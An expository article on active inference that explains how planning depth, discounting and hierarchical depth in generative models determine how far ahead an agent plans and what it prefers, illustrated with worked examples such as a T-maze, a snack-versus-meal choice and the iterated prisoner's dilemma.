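# Temporal Depth in Active Inference as a Measure of How Far Ahead an Agent Plans and Cares

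## Generative models, preferences and action in active inference

Active inference is a mathematical framework for describing how organisms and machines perceive, decide and act. It grew out of computational neuroscience, largely through the work of Karl Friston. It treats an agent as acting on a generative model, which is a probabilistic model of how hidden states of the world and the agent's own actions produce its observations. Such a model covers some span of time, which could be a single moment or years. Can that span measure how far ahead the agent plans and how far ahead it cares?

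Active inference specifies how far ahead an agent plans separately from what it prefers. *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) defines an agent by components that include a generative model, a set of action sequences of a fixed length, and a preferred probability distribution over states or observations. The modeller can change the length of the sequences and the preferences independently. The framework leaves many such decisions open, and *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026) describes it as a set of axioms for constructing models, more than a model of any one process. The time span of an agent's model therefore depends partly on how the modeller chose to specify it.

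### Hidden states, observations and the four arrays

Hidden states are features of the world that the agent cannot perceive directly and has to infer from its observations. In an example from *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020), the hidden state is the temperature of a heat source, and the observation is the warmth that a temperature receptor registers.

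The standard version of the theory divides time into steps and allows a finite number of states, observations and actions. A small maze, which van Oostrum, Langer and Ay (2024), in *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time*, work through in full, is enough to show all its parts. The maze has the shape of a T. The agent starts at the centre, and a reward lies in either the left arm or the right arm. A fourth location holds a cue that points to the correct arm. The hidden state has two components, the agent's location and the side the reward is on. Four arrays then specify the agent:

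- A gives the probability of each observation in each state. At the cue location the cue always matches the reward's side; anywhere else the cue signal is a coin flip. The correct arm yields a reward with probability 0.98, and the wrong arm yields a loss with probability 0.98.
- B gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action. Moves from the centre always succeed, and the reward never changes sides.
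- C holds the prior preferences, the probabilities the agent assigns to outcomes as ones it expects and wants to meet.
- D gives the agent's beliefs about the state at the start. Here the two sides are equally likely. (In models with several levels, D also lets a slow level set the starting state of the faster level beneath it.)

Van Oostrum and colleagues set the agent's preferences, C, by scoring reward 3, no reward 2 and loss 1. They describe these scores as unnormalised probabilities, but their published choice probabilities fit only if the scores are logarithms of probabilities. On that reading, the agent's preferences are about 67% for reward, 24% for no reward and 9% for loss.

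Authors differ on whether the preference distribution C belongs to the generative model. Friston, Parr and de Vries (2017), in *The graphical brain*, list it among the model's parameters because the probability of each policy (a sequence of actions the agent could take) depends on it. Van Oostrum and colleagues keep it separate from the model. The choice affects what "the span of the model" could mean. If C is separate, a description of how far the model extends in time doesn't cover what the agent wants.

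Friston and colleagues also distinguish the generative model from the generative process, which produces the observations. An agent's model can differ from that process, so it may extend far into the future and still be wrong about most of it.

### Variational free energy and perception

In active inference, perception means revising beliefs about hidden states after an observation. "Belief" here means only a probability distribution. Bayes' rule gives the exact revision, but computing it is intractable for large models, so active inference solves an easier problem, which is to find the belief $q(s)$ that minimizes a quantity called variational free energy.

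$$F = \mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\big[\ln q(s) - \ln p(o,s)\big] = D_{KL}\big[q(s)\,\|\,p(s|o)\big] - \ln p(o)$$

Here $p(o,s)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the observation and the state together, and $\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}$ is an average over the agent's current belief. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, measures how far one distribution departs from another and is zero when they are the same. The last term, $-\ln p(o)$, is the surprise of the observation, which is large when the model gave the observation a low probability, whether or not the agent feels anything. Changing the belief after the observation has arrived does not change its surprise, so perception can lower $F$ only by moving $q(s)$ towards the correct posterior $p(s|o)$.

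Suppose the agent has gone straight to the right arm and found a reward. If it keeps its old belief of 50% for each side, $F$ is 1.97 (counting only the reward signal). If it moves to 98% for the right side, as Bayes' rule requires, $F$ falls to 0.69. This is the lowest value $F$ can take, and it equals the surprise of an event with probability one half.

$F$ scores beliefs against observations that the agent has already made. Decisions need a score for observations it has not made yet.

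### Expected free energy and choice

That score is the expected free energy $G$ of a policy. The agent uses A and B to predict which states and outcomes would follow from the policy, then adds up a cost for each future step $\tau$:

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{\tau} \Big( \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[q(o_\tau|\pi)\,\|\,p_C(o_\tau)\big]}_{\text{risk}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(s_\tau|\pi)}\big[H[p(o_\tau|s_\tau)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}} \Big)$$

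The sum runs over the future steps the agent evaluates, and the number of these steps is its planning depth. Writing $G$ as a sum relies on a common simplification that treats the agent's beliefs about different steps as independent.

Risk is the divergence of the outcomes the agent predicts, $q(o_\tau|\pi)$, from the outcomes it prefers, $p_C(o_\tau)$. Ambiguity is the uncertainty (the entropy $H$) that would remain about the observation even if the agent knew the hidden state. For example, switching on the light in a dark room lowers the ambiguity. Da Costa and colleagues measure risk over hidden states instead of outcomes, and the two versions nearly agree when the agent's inferences are accurate.

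The same quantity splits in a second way. For each step,

$$G_\tau(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o_\tau|\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[q(s_\tau|o_\tau,\pi)\,\|\,q(s_\tau|\pi)]\big]}_{\text{epistemic value}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o_\tau|\pi)}\big[\ln p_C(o_\tau)\big]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}$$

Epistemic value is how much the agent expects the coming observation to change its beliefs about the hidden state. Pragmatic value is the average log preference of the outcomes the agent predicts. Lower $G$ is better, so both values enter it with a minus sign. A good policy is informative, leads to preferred outcomes, or does some of each.

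A softmax function turns the scores into probabilities of choice:

$$P(\pi) = \frac{e^{-G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-G(\pi')}}$$

A policy is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as one whose $G$ is higher by 1. In the scheme of van Oostrum and colleagues, the agent samples a policy from this distribution, carries out its first action, discards the rest and repeats the process at the next step. In other versions, the agent adds up the probabilities of all policies that begin with each action and takes the action with the largest total.

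In the maze, the agent's first decision is whether to look at the cue or to guess an arm. One step ahead, the scores are these (a constant that is the same for every move drops out in the softmax):

| First move | Pragmatic value | Epistemic value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the centre | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Go to the left arm | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Go to the right arm | 2.00 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
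| Go to the cue | 2.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

All four moves have the same pragmatic value, because a guess is equally likely to bring 3 or 1, which averages 2. They differ in epistemic value. The cue reveals which side the reward is on, which is worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69 (one bit). A guess is nearly as informative, because getting a reward or a loss also reveals the side, except in the 2% of cases where the outcome is misleading. These probabilities match those van Oostrum and colleagues published for the first move of a two-move plan.

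Suppose the cue points right. The agent now has nothing left to learn, so every epistemic value is zero and only preferences count. The right arm scores 2.96, the left arm 1.04 and the other two places 2 each. Softmax gives the right arm a probability of about 0.52 and the left arm about 0.08.

The balance between checking the cue and guessing an arm depends on C. If the score for reward rises from 3 to 4 and everything else stays the same, each arm has a probability of 0.33 on the first move and the cue only 0.22.

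In this example, an agent that cared only about its expected score and looked one step ahead would have no reason to visit the cue, since all four moves have an expected score of 2. It would value the cue only if it also counted the following move, when knowing the correct arm raises the expected score from 2 to 2.96. The active inference agent favours the cue without counting the following move, because information counts directly in its score. Seeking out information is therefore weak evidence that an agent has planned what to do with it.

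### How preferences differ from rewards

Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, trains agents with a reward function that assigns a number to each state. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Active inference instead assigns each state a probability, originally for a biological reason. An organism stays alive by keeping to a narrow range of conditions. A human body spends nearly all its time close to 37°C, so a probability distribution over its usual temperatures also describes the temperatures it needs. *Deep temporal models and active inference* (Friston, Rosch and colleagues, 2018) describes valuable outcomes as ones the agent expects to encounter, and undesirable outcomes, such as being in pain, as surprising ones. Preferences therefore work like optimistic predictions that the agent acts to make true.

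Because preferences are expressed as probabilities, their logarithms are in the same units as information gain, so the agent can add the two without a separately tuned bonus for exploring.

In theory, it is easy to translate between rewards and preferences. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020) set the preference for a state in proportion to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the state's reward and $\beta > 0$ measures how strongly the agent is drawn to rewarding states. Log preferences then act as rewards, up to a constant. But an agent that minimises $G$ under these preferences is still not a reward maximiser, for at least two reasons.

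A preference distribution is a target for the whole spread of outcomes. Take the maze agent's preferences of 67% for a reward, 24% for nothing and 9% for a loss, and suppose that it observes states directly, so that ambiguity vanishes and $G$ is risk alone. A guaranteed reward has a risk of 0.41, while a lottery over the three outcomes in exactly those proportions has a risk of zero. The agent therefore prefers the lottery, whereas a reward maximiser would take the guaranteed reward. This difference fades as $\beta$ grows. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in the limit, where all the preference sits on the best outcomes, the action sequence with the lowest expected free energy also has the highest expected reward. Whether the agent's step-by-step choices are then optimal depends on how it evaluates later steps. Below that limit, the size of $\beta$ affects behaviour. Doubling all the scores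 in the maze does not change what a reward maximiser would do, but for the active inference agent that has seen the cue, it raises the probability of choosing the correct arm from 0.52 to 0.76.

The second is epistemic value. A reward maximiser with perfect foresight also gathers information, but only to gain later reward. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, proves that if an agent ignores what it will learn later, adding epistemic value brings its behaviour closer to this optimum. Wei also notes that the chance to learn more may distract the agent from collecting reward.

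The translation also faces a philosophical objection. *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025) formally connects expected utility in economics to active inference through an agent with limited capacity for deliberation. Preferences in the two frameworks coincide only if utility is linear or if active inference lets each agent have its own utility function. The second option is hard to reconcile with the theory's aim of deriving preferences from the physics of things that persist. The issue doesn't arise in most simulations, because the modeller sets the preferences, C, by hand.

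An agent's behaviour may not show what C contains. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026) compares two ways of making a simulated agent put an urgent bodily need first. One changes A to sharpen the agent's sensing of its own body, and the other changes C to reweight its preferences. Both can produce the same survival, so survival alone cannot show which mechanism the agent uses, though measurements of its internal beliefs might. The comparison covers only these two mechanisms and is not a general proof.

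C can also vary over time. In *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) trained agents to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite one. Every agent looked exactly four moves ahead and evaluated the same 256 policies, six of which reach the goal, but the agents differed in what they preferred at each move. Some had a single fixed preference for the final square, while others had a different preference for each step, which marked out a path. Agents whose step-by-step preferences were sharply concentrated on one square at a time all reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Agents with a fixed preference learned more slowly and kept making mistakes, but they discovered all six routes and learned more about how the grid works.

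## Planning depth: how many steps ahead an agent evaluates

An agent's planning depth, the number of future steps it evaluates before it acts, sets where the sum of expected free energy stops. An agent at time $t$ with planning depth $H$ gives each policy the score

$$G(\pi) = \sum_{\tau=t+1}^{t+H} G_\tau(\pi)$$

where $G_\tau(\pi)$ is the risk plus the ambiguity that the agent predicts for step $\tau$. Outcomes after step $t+H$ have no effect on the score, however good or bad they are.

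Biehl (2018), in *Geometry of Friston's active inference*, points out that the sum may end at the final step of the task or always $n$ steps ahead of the present. Planning depth stays at $n$ if the end moves with the agent, but shrinks with each step if the end is fixed. For example, an agent that plans a ten-step task to its end has a depth of ten at the start and one before its last move.

### A snack now or a meal later

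Suppose an agent can go left or right and knows what will follow. Going left brings a snack at the first step and nothing after that. Going right brings nothing for two steps and then a meal. The agent's prior preferences are 0.1 for nothing, 0.2 for a snack and 0.7 for a meal.

Since the outcomes are certain, the agent has nothing to learn and faces no ambiguity. The risk of a certain outcome is minus the logarithm of its preferred probability, so $e^{-G}$ for each policy is the product of the preferred probabilities of its outcomes. The softmax odds between the two policies are the ratio of these products.

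| Planning depth | Left | Right | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2 to 1 for left |
| 2 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 2 to 1 for left |
| 3 | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002 | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.007 | 3.5 to 1 for right |

With the same preferences, the agent goes left with probability 0.67 at depth 2 and right with probability 0.78 at depth 3. Increasing the depth from 1 to 2 does not change the probabilities, because neither policy yields anything at the second step. Extra depth affects a choice only if the policies lead to different outcomes in the added steps.

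*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence on planning depth in simulations of the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The planning agent weighted its own payoff at 0.7 and its partner's at 0.3. One of its partners played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's previous move. The agent cooperated with this partner at a rate of 0.470 at depth 1 and 0.947 at depth 2, and its average payoff per round rose from about 2.4 to 2.9.

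The jump follows from the payoffs. If the partner is sure to cooperate, the agent's weighted payoff is 3.0 for cooperating and 3.5 for defecting. If the partner is sure to defect, it is 1.5 for cooperating and 1.0 for defecting. An agent that looks only at the present round therefore gains 0.5 by defecting against a cooperator. At depth 2, the agent also predicts that tit-for-tat will copy its present move in the next round. The next round is then worth at least 3.0 if the agent cooperates now and at most 1.5 if it defects. This difference of at least 1.5 outweighs the immediate gain of 0.5 from defecting.

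Planning further ahead amplified whatever the agent's model predicted about its partner's response, and did not make agents more cooperative in general. Depth changed little against other fixed strategies, whose next move hardly depended on what the agent had just done. Albarracin and colleagues also paired a deeper planner with a partner that had the same weights but looked only one step ahead. When both gave the other's payoff a weight of 0.4, mutual cooperation fell from 0.529 to 0.461 as the planner's depth rose from 1 to 3.

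Albarracin and colleagues summed the scores of the steps without dividing by the number of steps, $H$. Dividing would have shrunk the differences between policies and made the softmax choices more random, so a comparison across depths would have confused the effect of planning further ahead with the effect of more random choices. In the snack example, it would cut the odds at depth 3 from 3.5:1 to about 1.5:1. But the plain sum can also change how decisive an agent looks. If one policy has an outcome twice as preferred as the other's at every step, the odds in its favour are 2:1 at depth 1 and 8:1 at depth 3.

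### Why the number of policies grows exponentially

An agent with $|U|$ actions that plans $H$ steps ahead has $|U|^H$ policies to compare, because each further step multiplies the number of policies by $|U|$. The prisoner's dilemma agent, which had two actions, compared eight policies at depth 3 and would have had to compare more than a billion at depth 30.

Storage is also a problem. Champion, Da Costa and colleagues (2021) note in *Branching Time Active Inference* that the standard scheme stores a separate belief about the hidden state for every policy at every time step, so the memory it needs is proportional to $|U|^H \times H \times |S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of possible hidden states.

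An agent can save computation by abandoning bad policies early. Da Costa and colleagues, in their paper on reward maximisation, suggest dropping an action sequence once its running total of expected free energy is much higher than the lowest total found so far. This is safe if the lowest total comes from a finished sequence, because risk and ambiguity are never negative, so the running total can't fall. The method doesn't help much when many policies have similar scores.

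### Sophisticated inference

In the standard scheme, a policy is a fixed list of actions. In the T-shaped maze of the previous section, the agent can compare "cue, then left" with "cue, then right", but it cannot consider "cue, then wherever the cue points", so each policy still ends in a guess about which way to turn.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, removed this restriction by defining expected free energy recursively:

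$$G(o_\tau, u_\tau) = \text{risk} + \text{ambiguity} + \mathbb{E}\big[G(o_{\tau+1}, u_{\tau+1})\big]$$

Here $u_\tau$ is an action, and the risk and ambiguity are for the next step. For each action, the agent predicts what it might observe, works out what it would then believe, and scores the actions it would be likely to take with those beliefs. It averages these later scores and adds them to the score of the first action. The recursion stops at the planning depth. The name comes from economics, where a sophisticated agent has beliefs about beliefs.

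The recursion therefore gives the cue credit for the better choice it makes possible at the second move, which one-step scoring leaves out.

Friston and colleagues ran a simulated rat through 32 trials in a similar maze, where the reward was always on the left after the first couple of trials. With a depth of two, the rat checked the cue confidently until trial 16, when it began going straight to the left arm. With a depth of one, it was less sure about visiting the cue but switched earlier, at trial 10, so greater depth was no advantage here.

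The result changed when Friston and colleagues made the cue location mildly unpleasant, with a penalty of 1. The depth-2 rat still visited the cue, but the depth-1 rat stayed at the centre and learned nothing. The cue's epistemic value, at most 0.69, was too small to outweigh the penalty unless the rat also counted the reward that the information would help it get.

Friston and colleagues then tested deeper planning on an eight-by-eight grid, where some squares gave the rat a mild shock and it preferred to be near the centre. At depths below four, the rat got stuck behind a barrier of shock squares close to the target, because every short detour scored worse than staying put. At a depth of four, it found the shortest path. The rat had eight moves, twice its planning depth, but it only had to see past the barrier because its preference grew stronger closer to the centre. The depth a task requires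 therefore depends on the shape of the agent's preferences as well as the distance to the goal.

Planning over observations adds even more branches. Five actions and 64 possible states give 320 combinations per step, or about 10 billion paths at depth 4. Friston and colleagues made the search manageable by cutting off any branch whose action or outcome had a probability below 1/16. The rat usually evaluated only several hundred paths, which took a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer.

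*On efficient computation in active inference* (2023) warns that this shortcut can make an agent miss preferred observations deeper in the tree. Suppose the preferences in the snack example were 0.01 for nothing, 0.20 for a snack and 0.79 for a meal. A full search to depth 3 would favour going right by about 4 to 1. But judged by its first step alone, going right would have a probability of only 1/21, so the agent would cut that branch before reaching the meal, even though its nominal planning depth was still 3.

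Da Costa and colleagues proved that the standard active inference scheme is guaranteed to choose reward-maximising actions only at a planning depth of 1, while sophisticated inference chooses them at any finite depth. Both results assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, infers hidden states exactly and puts all its preference on the most rewarding outcomes.

The difference comes from which futures the agent includes in its evaluation. Sophisticated inference includes only the actions the agent would choose in each situation it might reach, while the standard scheme also includes courses of action the agent would abandon once it saw where it was. In the limit Da Costa and colleagues consider, sophisticated inference coincides with backward induction, a method that finds the best action for every situation at the last decision, then at the one before, and so on back to the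 present.

The guarantee applies only to reward within the planning depth. A depth-2 agent that takes the snack has chosen optimally for the two steps it evaluates. Da Costa and colleagues also point out that the published version of sophisticated inference generally makes approximate inferences, so its performance in practice depends on how accurate those inferences are.

The same recursion can include other agents. In *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (2025), the search alternates between the agent's own actions and another agent's, along with the observations each would make. This lets the agent account for the other agent's responses when planning, but it adds another layer of branches to every step.

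### Growing the search tree selectively

An agent can also limit the work by concentrating on the most promising branches. Monte Carlo tree search, a family of algorithms used by Go programs such as AlphaGo Zero, builds a tree of possible futures a little at a time. Champion and colleagues adapted this approach to active inference by making the tree part of the generative model. Each node represents a hidden state the agent could reach and the observation that state would produce.

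The agent begins at the present and moves down the tree. At every fork, it takes the branch $J$ with the highest value of

$$-\bar{g}_J + C_p\sqrt{\frac{\ln n}{n_J}}$$

where $\bar{g}_J$ is the branch's average cost so far, $n_J$ is how often the agent has selected the branch, $n$ is how often it has visited the fork, and $C_p$ is a constant. The first term favours branches that look good, and the second favours branches the agent has neglected. When the agent reaches the edge of the tree, it adds one new node for each action, predicts the states and observations there, and computes their expected free energy. It then passes the lowest cost back up the tree to update the averages. After a set number of expansions, $K$, it acts.

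Champion and colleagues show that passing costs backward in this way corresponds to sophisticated inference. Passing costs forward instead, towards the tips of the branches, corresponds to standard active inference.

In a companion paper with the same main title, Champion, Bowman and Grześ (2021) calculated that the method's time and memory use grow linearly with $K$. They also tested it on branching graphs where an agent has to look far ahead to tell the right path from traps. Both this method and the standard scheme succeeded on small graphs, but on larger ones the standard scheme became intractable while the branching-time agent still succeeded. In mazes, a deeper search and better-designed preferences each helped the agent avoid getting stuck, which fits the result from the eight-by-eight grid.

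The method does not always reduce the search, because a task that requires the whole tree still takes exponentially many expansions. It also makes planning depth uneven. One branch of the tree might extend twenty steps and another only two, so no single value of $H$ describes how far ahead the agent evaluated.

*Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) uses expected free energy to estimate the value of the points where a Monte Carlo search stops, which lets an agent plan further ahead than an exact search can.

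### Reasoning backward from a goal

An agent with a definite goal can avoid most of the forward search. In *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour*, Friston, Salvatori and colleagues (2023) gave agents an intended end state in addition to their preferences over outcomes, a method they call inductive planning.

The agent begins with the intended state and lists every state from which one move could reach it. It then lists every state from which one move could reach those, and repeats this until the list includes its present state. The number of repetitions is the length of the shortest path. In an example with 100 states, the agent is in state 20 and intends to reach state 64, which is 12 steps away. Its next move must take it to a state no more than 11 steps from the goal. The agent adds a large penalty to any action that leads elsewhere, then chooses among the remaining actions by their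 expected free energy as usual.

This takes little computation because the agent only has to check which transitions are possible, without scoring any policies. It can reach distant goals while evaluating expected free energy only a few steps ahead. For example, if the agent in the snack example intended to reach the meal, it would go right even at depth 1, because the meal is unreachable after going left.

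Friston and colleagues tested inductive planning on simulated Pong. An agent without intended states could play on a small court but struggled on a harder one. When they gave the agent the intention of hitting the ball, it mastered the harder court in less than three minutes of simulated time.

The method works only if the agent has precise beliefs about which state it is in and which transitions are possible. It also separates planning depth from the distance to the goal, so an agent's next move can depend on a state 12 steps away even though it never evaluates the expected free energy of outcomes that far ahead.

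### Predicting the end of the horizon in one jump

*Deep Active Inference Agents for Delayed and Long-Horizon Environments* (Taheri Yeganeh, Jafari and Matta, 2025) addresses tasks where an action's effects appear only after tens or hundreds of steps. Predicting that many steps one at a time is slow, and errors can accumulate.

Taheri Yeganeh and colleagues built an agent that uses a neural network to choose actions from its observations. A second network, part of the generative model, takes the present hidden state and a representation of the first network. It predicts the hidden state $H$ steps later in one jump, assuming the first network will not change in the meantime. The agent computes the expected free energy of the observation it predicts for that moment, then adjusts the first network slightly in the direction that lowers this expected free energy. This single gradient step replaces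 the search over policies. They found that the agent made effective decisions in a simulation of a realistic industrial system.

An agent that jumps $H$ steps evaluates the outcome $H$ steps away but none of the outcomes before it, unless the final observation includes a record of what happened on the way. A jump of $H$ steps is therefore different from a planning depth of $H$. In the snack example, an agent that jumped straight to the third step would choose between the meal and nothing. Because the snack would no longer count, the agent would favour going right by 7 to 1 instead of 3.5 to 1.

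### A cut-off and gradual discounting

A finite planning depth is a cut-off. Every step up to $H$ has full weight and every later step has none. An agent can also discount the future gradually, by giving each step a little less weight than the one before:

$$G_\gamma(\pi) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1}\, G_{t+k}(\pi), \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

Reinforcement learning often uses this kind of discounting. Da Costa and colleagues explain that it keeps the total finite when rewards are summed over infinitely many steps, and that a sum with a fixed end doesn't need it. The same applies to expected free energy. If both policies in the snack example ended in nothing for ever, each would add 2.30 to its score at every step. Without discounting, both totals would be infinite and the agent could not compare them.

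*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) adds a discount factor to the recursive form of expected free energy used in active inference, and extends the sum over future steps indefinitely. If the result of every action is certain, minimising this quantity is the same as maximising discounted reward, where the reward for a state is the logarithm of its probability under the agent's preferences.

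A discounting agent also weighs its preference for the snack against its preference for the meal, but it multiplies the meal's value by $\gamma^2$ because the meal comes at the third step. Compared with nothing, the snack is worth $\ln 2$, or 0.69, and the meal $\ln 7$, or 1.95. The agent favours going right if $\gamma^2 \times 1.95$ is more than 0.69, which requires a $\gamma$ above about 0.60 (assuming nothing follows the meal).

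An agent with a cut-off at depth 2 and an agent with $\gamma = 0.5$ would therefore both favour the snack, but they would respond differently to a better meal. Suppose the preferences change to 0.01 for nothing, 0.02 for a snack and 0.97 for a meal, so that the snack is still twice as preferred as nothing. The cut-off agent still favours going left by 2 to 1, and would do so no matter how good the meal became. The discounting agent now favours going right by about 1.6 to 1.

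### Steps and clock time

Planning depth is measured in steps, and a step can last any length of time. The clock time that planning covers, its reach, is the planning depth multiplied by the duration of a step. An agent with a depth of three has a reach of three seconds if its steps last a second, and three days if they last a day. Comparing two agents' planning depths is therefore a poor way to tell which one looks further ahead in time, unless their steps are equally long.

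The number of steps can also differ from the number of decisions. In *Learning Perception and Planning with Deep Active Inference*, Çatal, Verbelen and colleagues (2020) simulated a car that can climb a hill only after building up momentum. Their agent predicted 90 time steps but could switch between throttling left and throttling right only once every 30. This restriction left it three decisions to make and eight sequences to compare, instead of the roughly $10^{27}$ it would have faced if it could choose at every step. Çatal and colleagues describe this as a search tree of depth 3, but the agent's planning depth in the sense used here is 90, because it scored the outcomes of all 90 steps.

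Even this depth did not ensure that the agent would choose to back up first. Each step away from the summit added to the policy's risk, so throttling to the right from the start had the lowest total risk even when the car began at rest, although backing up first would get it to the top. The agent chose to back up only after Çatal and colleagues gave ambiguity ten times its usual weight.

Longer time steps let an agent plan further ahead without evaluating more policies, but they make its plans coarser. A model with slower upper levels can combine long steps with short ones.

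## Hierarchical depth: slow states and nested timescales

A model's hierarchical depth is the number of levels it has, each changing more slowly than the one below. Extra levels can let an agent plan across long stretches of time with little computation, but a model can represent a long stretch of time without the agent planning across it. Friston and colleagues set out the standard version of these models in *Deep temporal models and active inference*, published in 2017 and again in 2018.

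### How one level sets up the next

Two levels are enough to show the mechanism. The upper level has hidden states and transitions between them, like the single-level models described so far. Its D array gives, for each upper state, the probability of each starting state in the lower level. The lower level runs through a whole sequence of its own states before the upper level takes one step. It then starts again, with the new upper state setting the starting probabilities. Friston and colleagues compare this to a clock, whose second hand completes a circle for every tick of the minute hand.

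This schedule makes the upper level slow, because a state that sets how a sequence begins has to last as long as the sequence does.

The agent's belief about the upper state supplies a prior for the start of the lower sequence. That belief stays fixed while the lower sequence runs. When the sequence ends, the agent's conclusions about it become evidence about the upper state. An upper state can also change what the agent prefers at the lower level, because the lower level's C array can depend on it.

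### A simulated reader

Friston and colleagues tested the model on a simplified form of reading. Each "word" is a square of four quadrants, some of which contain a picture. "Flee" is a bird next to a cat, "feed" is a bird next to some seeds, and "wait" is a bird and seeds in opposite corners. A sentence has four words, and the simulated reader knows that only six sentences are possible. She has to decide whether the sentence is happy or sad. It is happy if its last two words are "feed" or "wait", and sad otherwise.

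The upper level tracks the sentence, the position of the current word and the reader's decision. At this level, she can move to the next word, or stop and declare the sentence happy or sad. The lower level tracks which word she is looking at, which quadrant her eyes are on, and whether the word is flipped horizontally or vertically, and her only choice there is where to look next.

In the run that Friston and colleagues describe, the sentence was "flee, wait, feed, wait". The reader saw a cat in the first quadrant of the first word and moved on at once, because only "flee" contains a cat. In the second word, the first quadrant and the opposite corner were both empty. A bird and cat side by side would have filled one of those corners, so the word could not be "flee". No possible sentence has "feed" in second place, so she settled on "wait". She worked out the third word in two eye movements.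 The fourth word resolved her remaining doubt between two of the six sentences, and she correctly declared the sentence happy.

She therefore read each word with one or two eye movements, although it had four quadrants. She was confident that the first word had a bird in its second quadrant, where she had never looked. She used her beliefs about the sentence to narrow down which words could come next, and her beliefs about the word to infer which pictures it contained.

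Friston and colleagues also simulated her brain responses, assuming that neural activity follows changes in her beliefs. They kept the pictures and eye movements the same and changed only her expectations. Reversing her expectation about the vertical flip of the last word produced a small change in the response that peaked at about 170 milliseconds. This resembled the mismatch negativity, an early brain response to an odd feature. When they instead made the whole sentence eight times less probable in advance, the change lasted longer and resembled the P300, a later response to events that are surprising in context. Combining the two violations mostly affected the early part of the response. They compared the shapes of the simulated curves with published recordings but did not fit the model to data.

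The reader's model spans a whole sentence, but she hardly plans. Her policies at each level differ only in the next action, so she chooses one eye movement at a time and one word at a time.

### Planning over 125 steps

Suppose a model has three levels and each level runs for five steps. One step at the top lasts five steps in the middle, and each of those lasts five at the bottom, so the model spans 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 bottom steps. If the agent has two actions at every step, a flat search over the whole span covers $2^{125}$ policies, about $4 \times 10^{37}$. With the hierarchy, the agent compares only $2^5 = 32$ policies at a time at each level.

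| Level | Duration of a step | Reach of a five-step plan | Plans made | Policies compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 25 | 125 | 1 | 32 |
| Middle | 5 | 25 | 5 | 160 |
| Bottom | 1 | 5 | 25 | 800 |

(Durations and reach are in bottom-level steps.) Altogether, the agent compares 992 policies. Even if every level planned again before each step, looking only to the end of its current sequence, the total would be 1,922.

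Every level plans five steps ahead, but the steps last longer at higher levels. Top-level plans therefore cover 125 bottom-level steps, but only in outline, while bottom-level plans cover five steps in detail.

*Discovering Temporal Structure*, a 2025 overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, notes that long steps also reduce the error that accumulates from one prediction to the next, because an agent needs fewer predictions to cover the same stretch of time.

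An agent can also avoid listing policies. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) treats the agent's own actions as the output of a hidden process, which the agent infers as it does the state of the world. In the simplest version, each action depends only on the one before. A richer version adds a hidden state that generates the actions, and the modeller can add another such process above it that runs on a slower timescale.

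### What the saving assumes about the world

The hierarchy can still allow every sequence of actions, because the bottom level makes 25 separate choices among 32 policies, and $32^{25} = 2^{125}$. However, the agent does not compare whole sequences with one another. It chooses the best five steps for the present stretch, assuming that they affect later stretches only through the states that the upper levels track.

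This assumption can fail. Suppose a driver's upper level records only which town she has reached. At the lower level, she takes the fastest road for the morning, which uses most of her fuel, and in the afternoon she can't reach the next town. A flat search over the whole day would have found the slower road that saves fuel. The hierarchy finds it only if the upper state also records how much fuel is left, and each such addition enlarges the upper level and increases the computation needed for planning.

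The world also has to change at about the rates the model assumes for its levels. In the schedule Friston and colleagues used, the upper belief cannot change until the lower sequence ends, even if relevant evidence arrives halfway through. The simulated reader partly avoids this delay by ending a sequence as soon as she is sure enough of the word. Friston and colleagues point out that a modeller could instead update both levels together.

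An upper-level plan works only if the lower level can carry it out. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot controller that acts every 0.03 seconds beneath another that changes its aim every 3 seconds. Over 30 seconds, the lower controller makes 1,000 decisions and the upper one makes 10. The upper problem is much shorter, but the robot still fails if the upper controller picks bad subgoals or the lower one has poorly trained skills.

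### Factors, levels and steps

*From pixels to planning* (Friston, Heins and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes hierarchical depth in a generative model from parametric, factorial and temporal depth. Parametric depth means that the model includes beliefs about its own parameters, such as the probabilities in A, and that learning can revise these beliefs.

A model has factorial depth if it splits the hidden state into separate factors, such as what an object is and where it is. The simulated reader's lower level has four factors: the word (three options), the quadrant (four options) and two kinds of flip (two settings each). These make 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, but the agent can store its beliefs as 3 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 11 probabilities if it treats the factors as independent. *Generative models, linguistic communication and active inference* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2020) splits states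 in the same way for an agent that plays Twenty Questions. The model keeps the form of a question separate from its content, so it doesn't need a state for every possible question.

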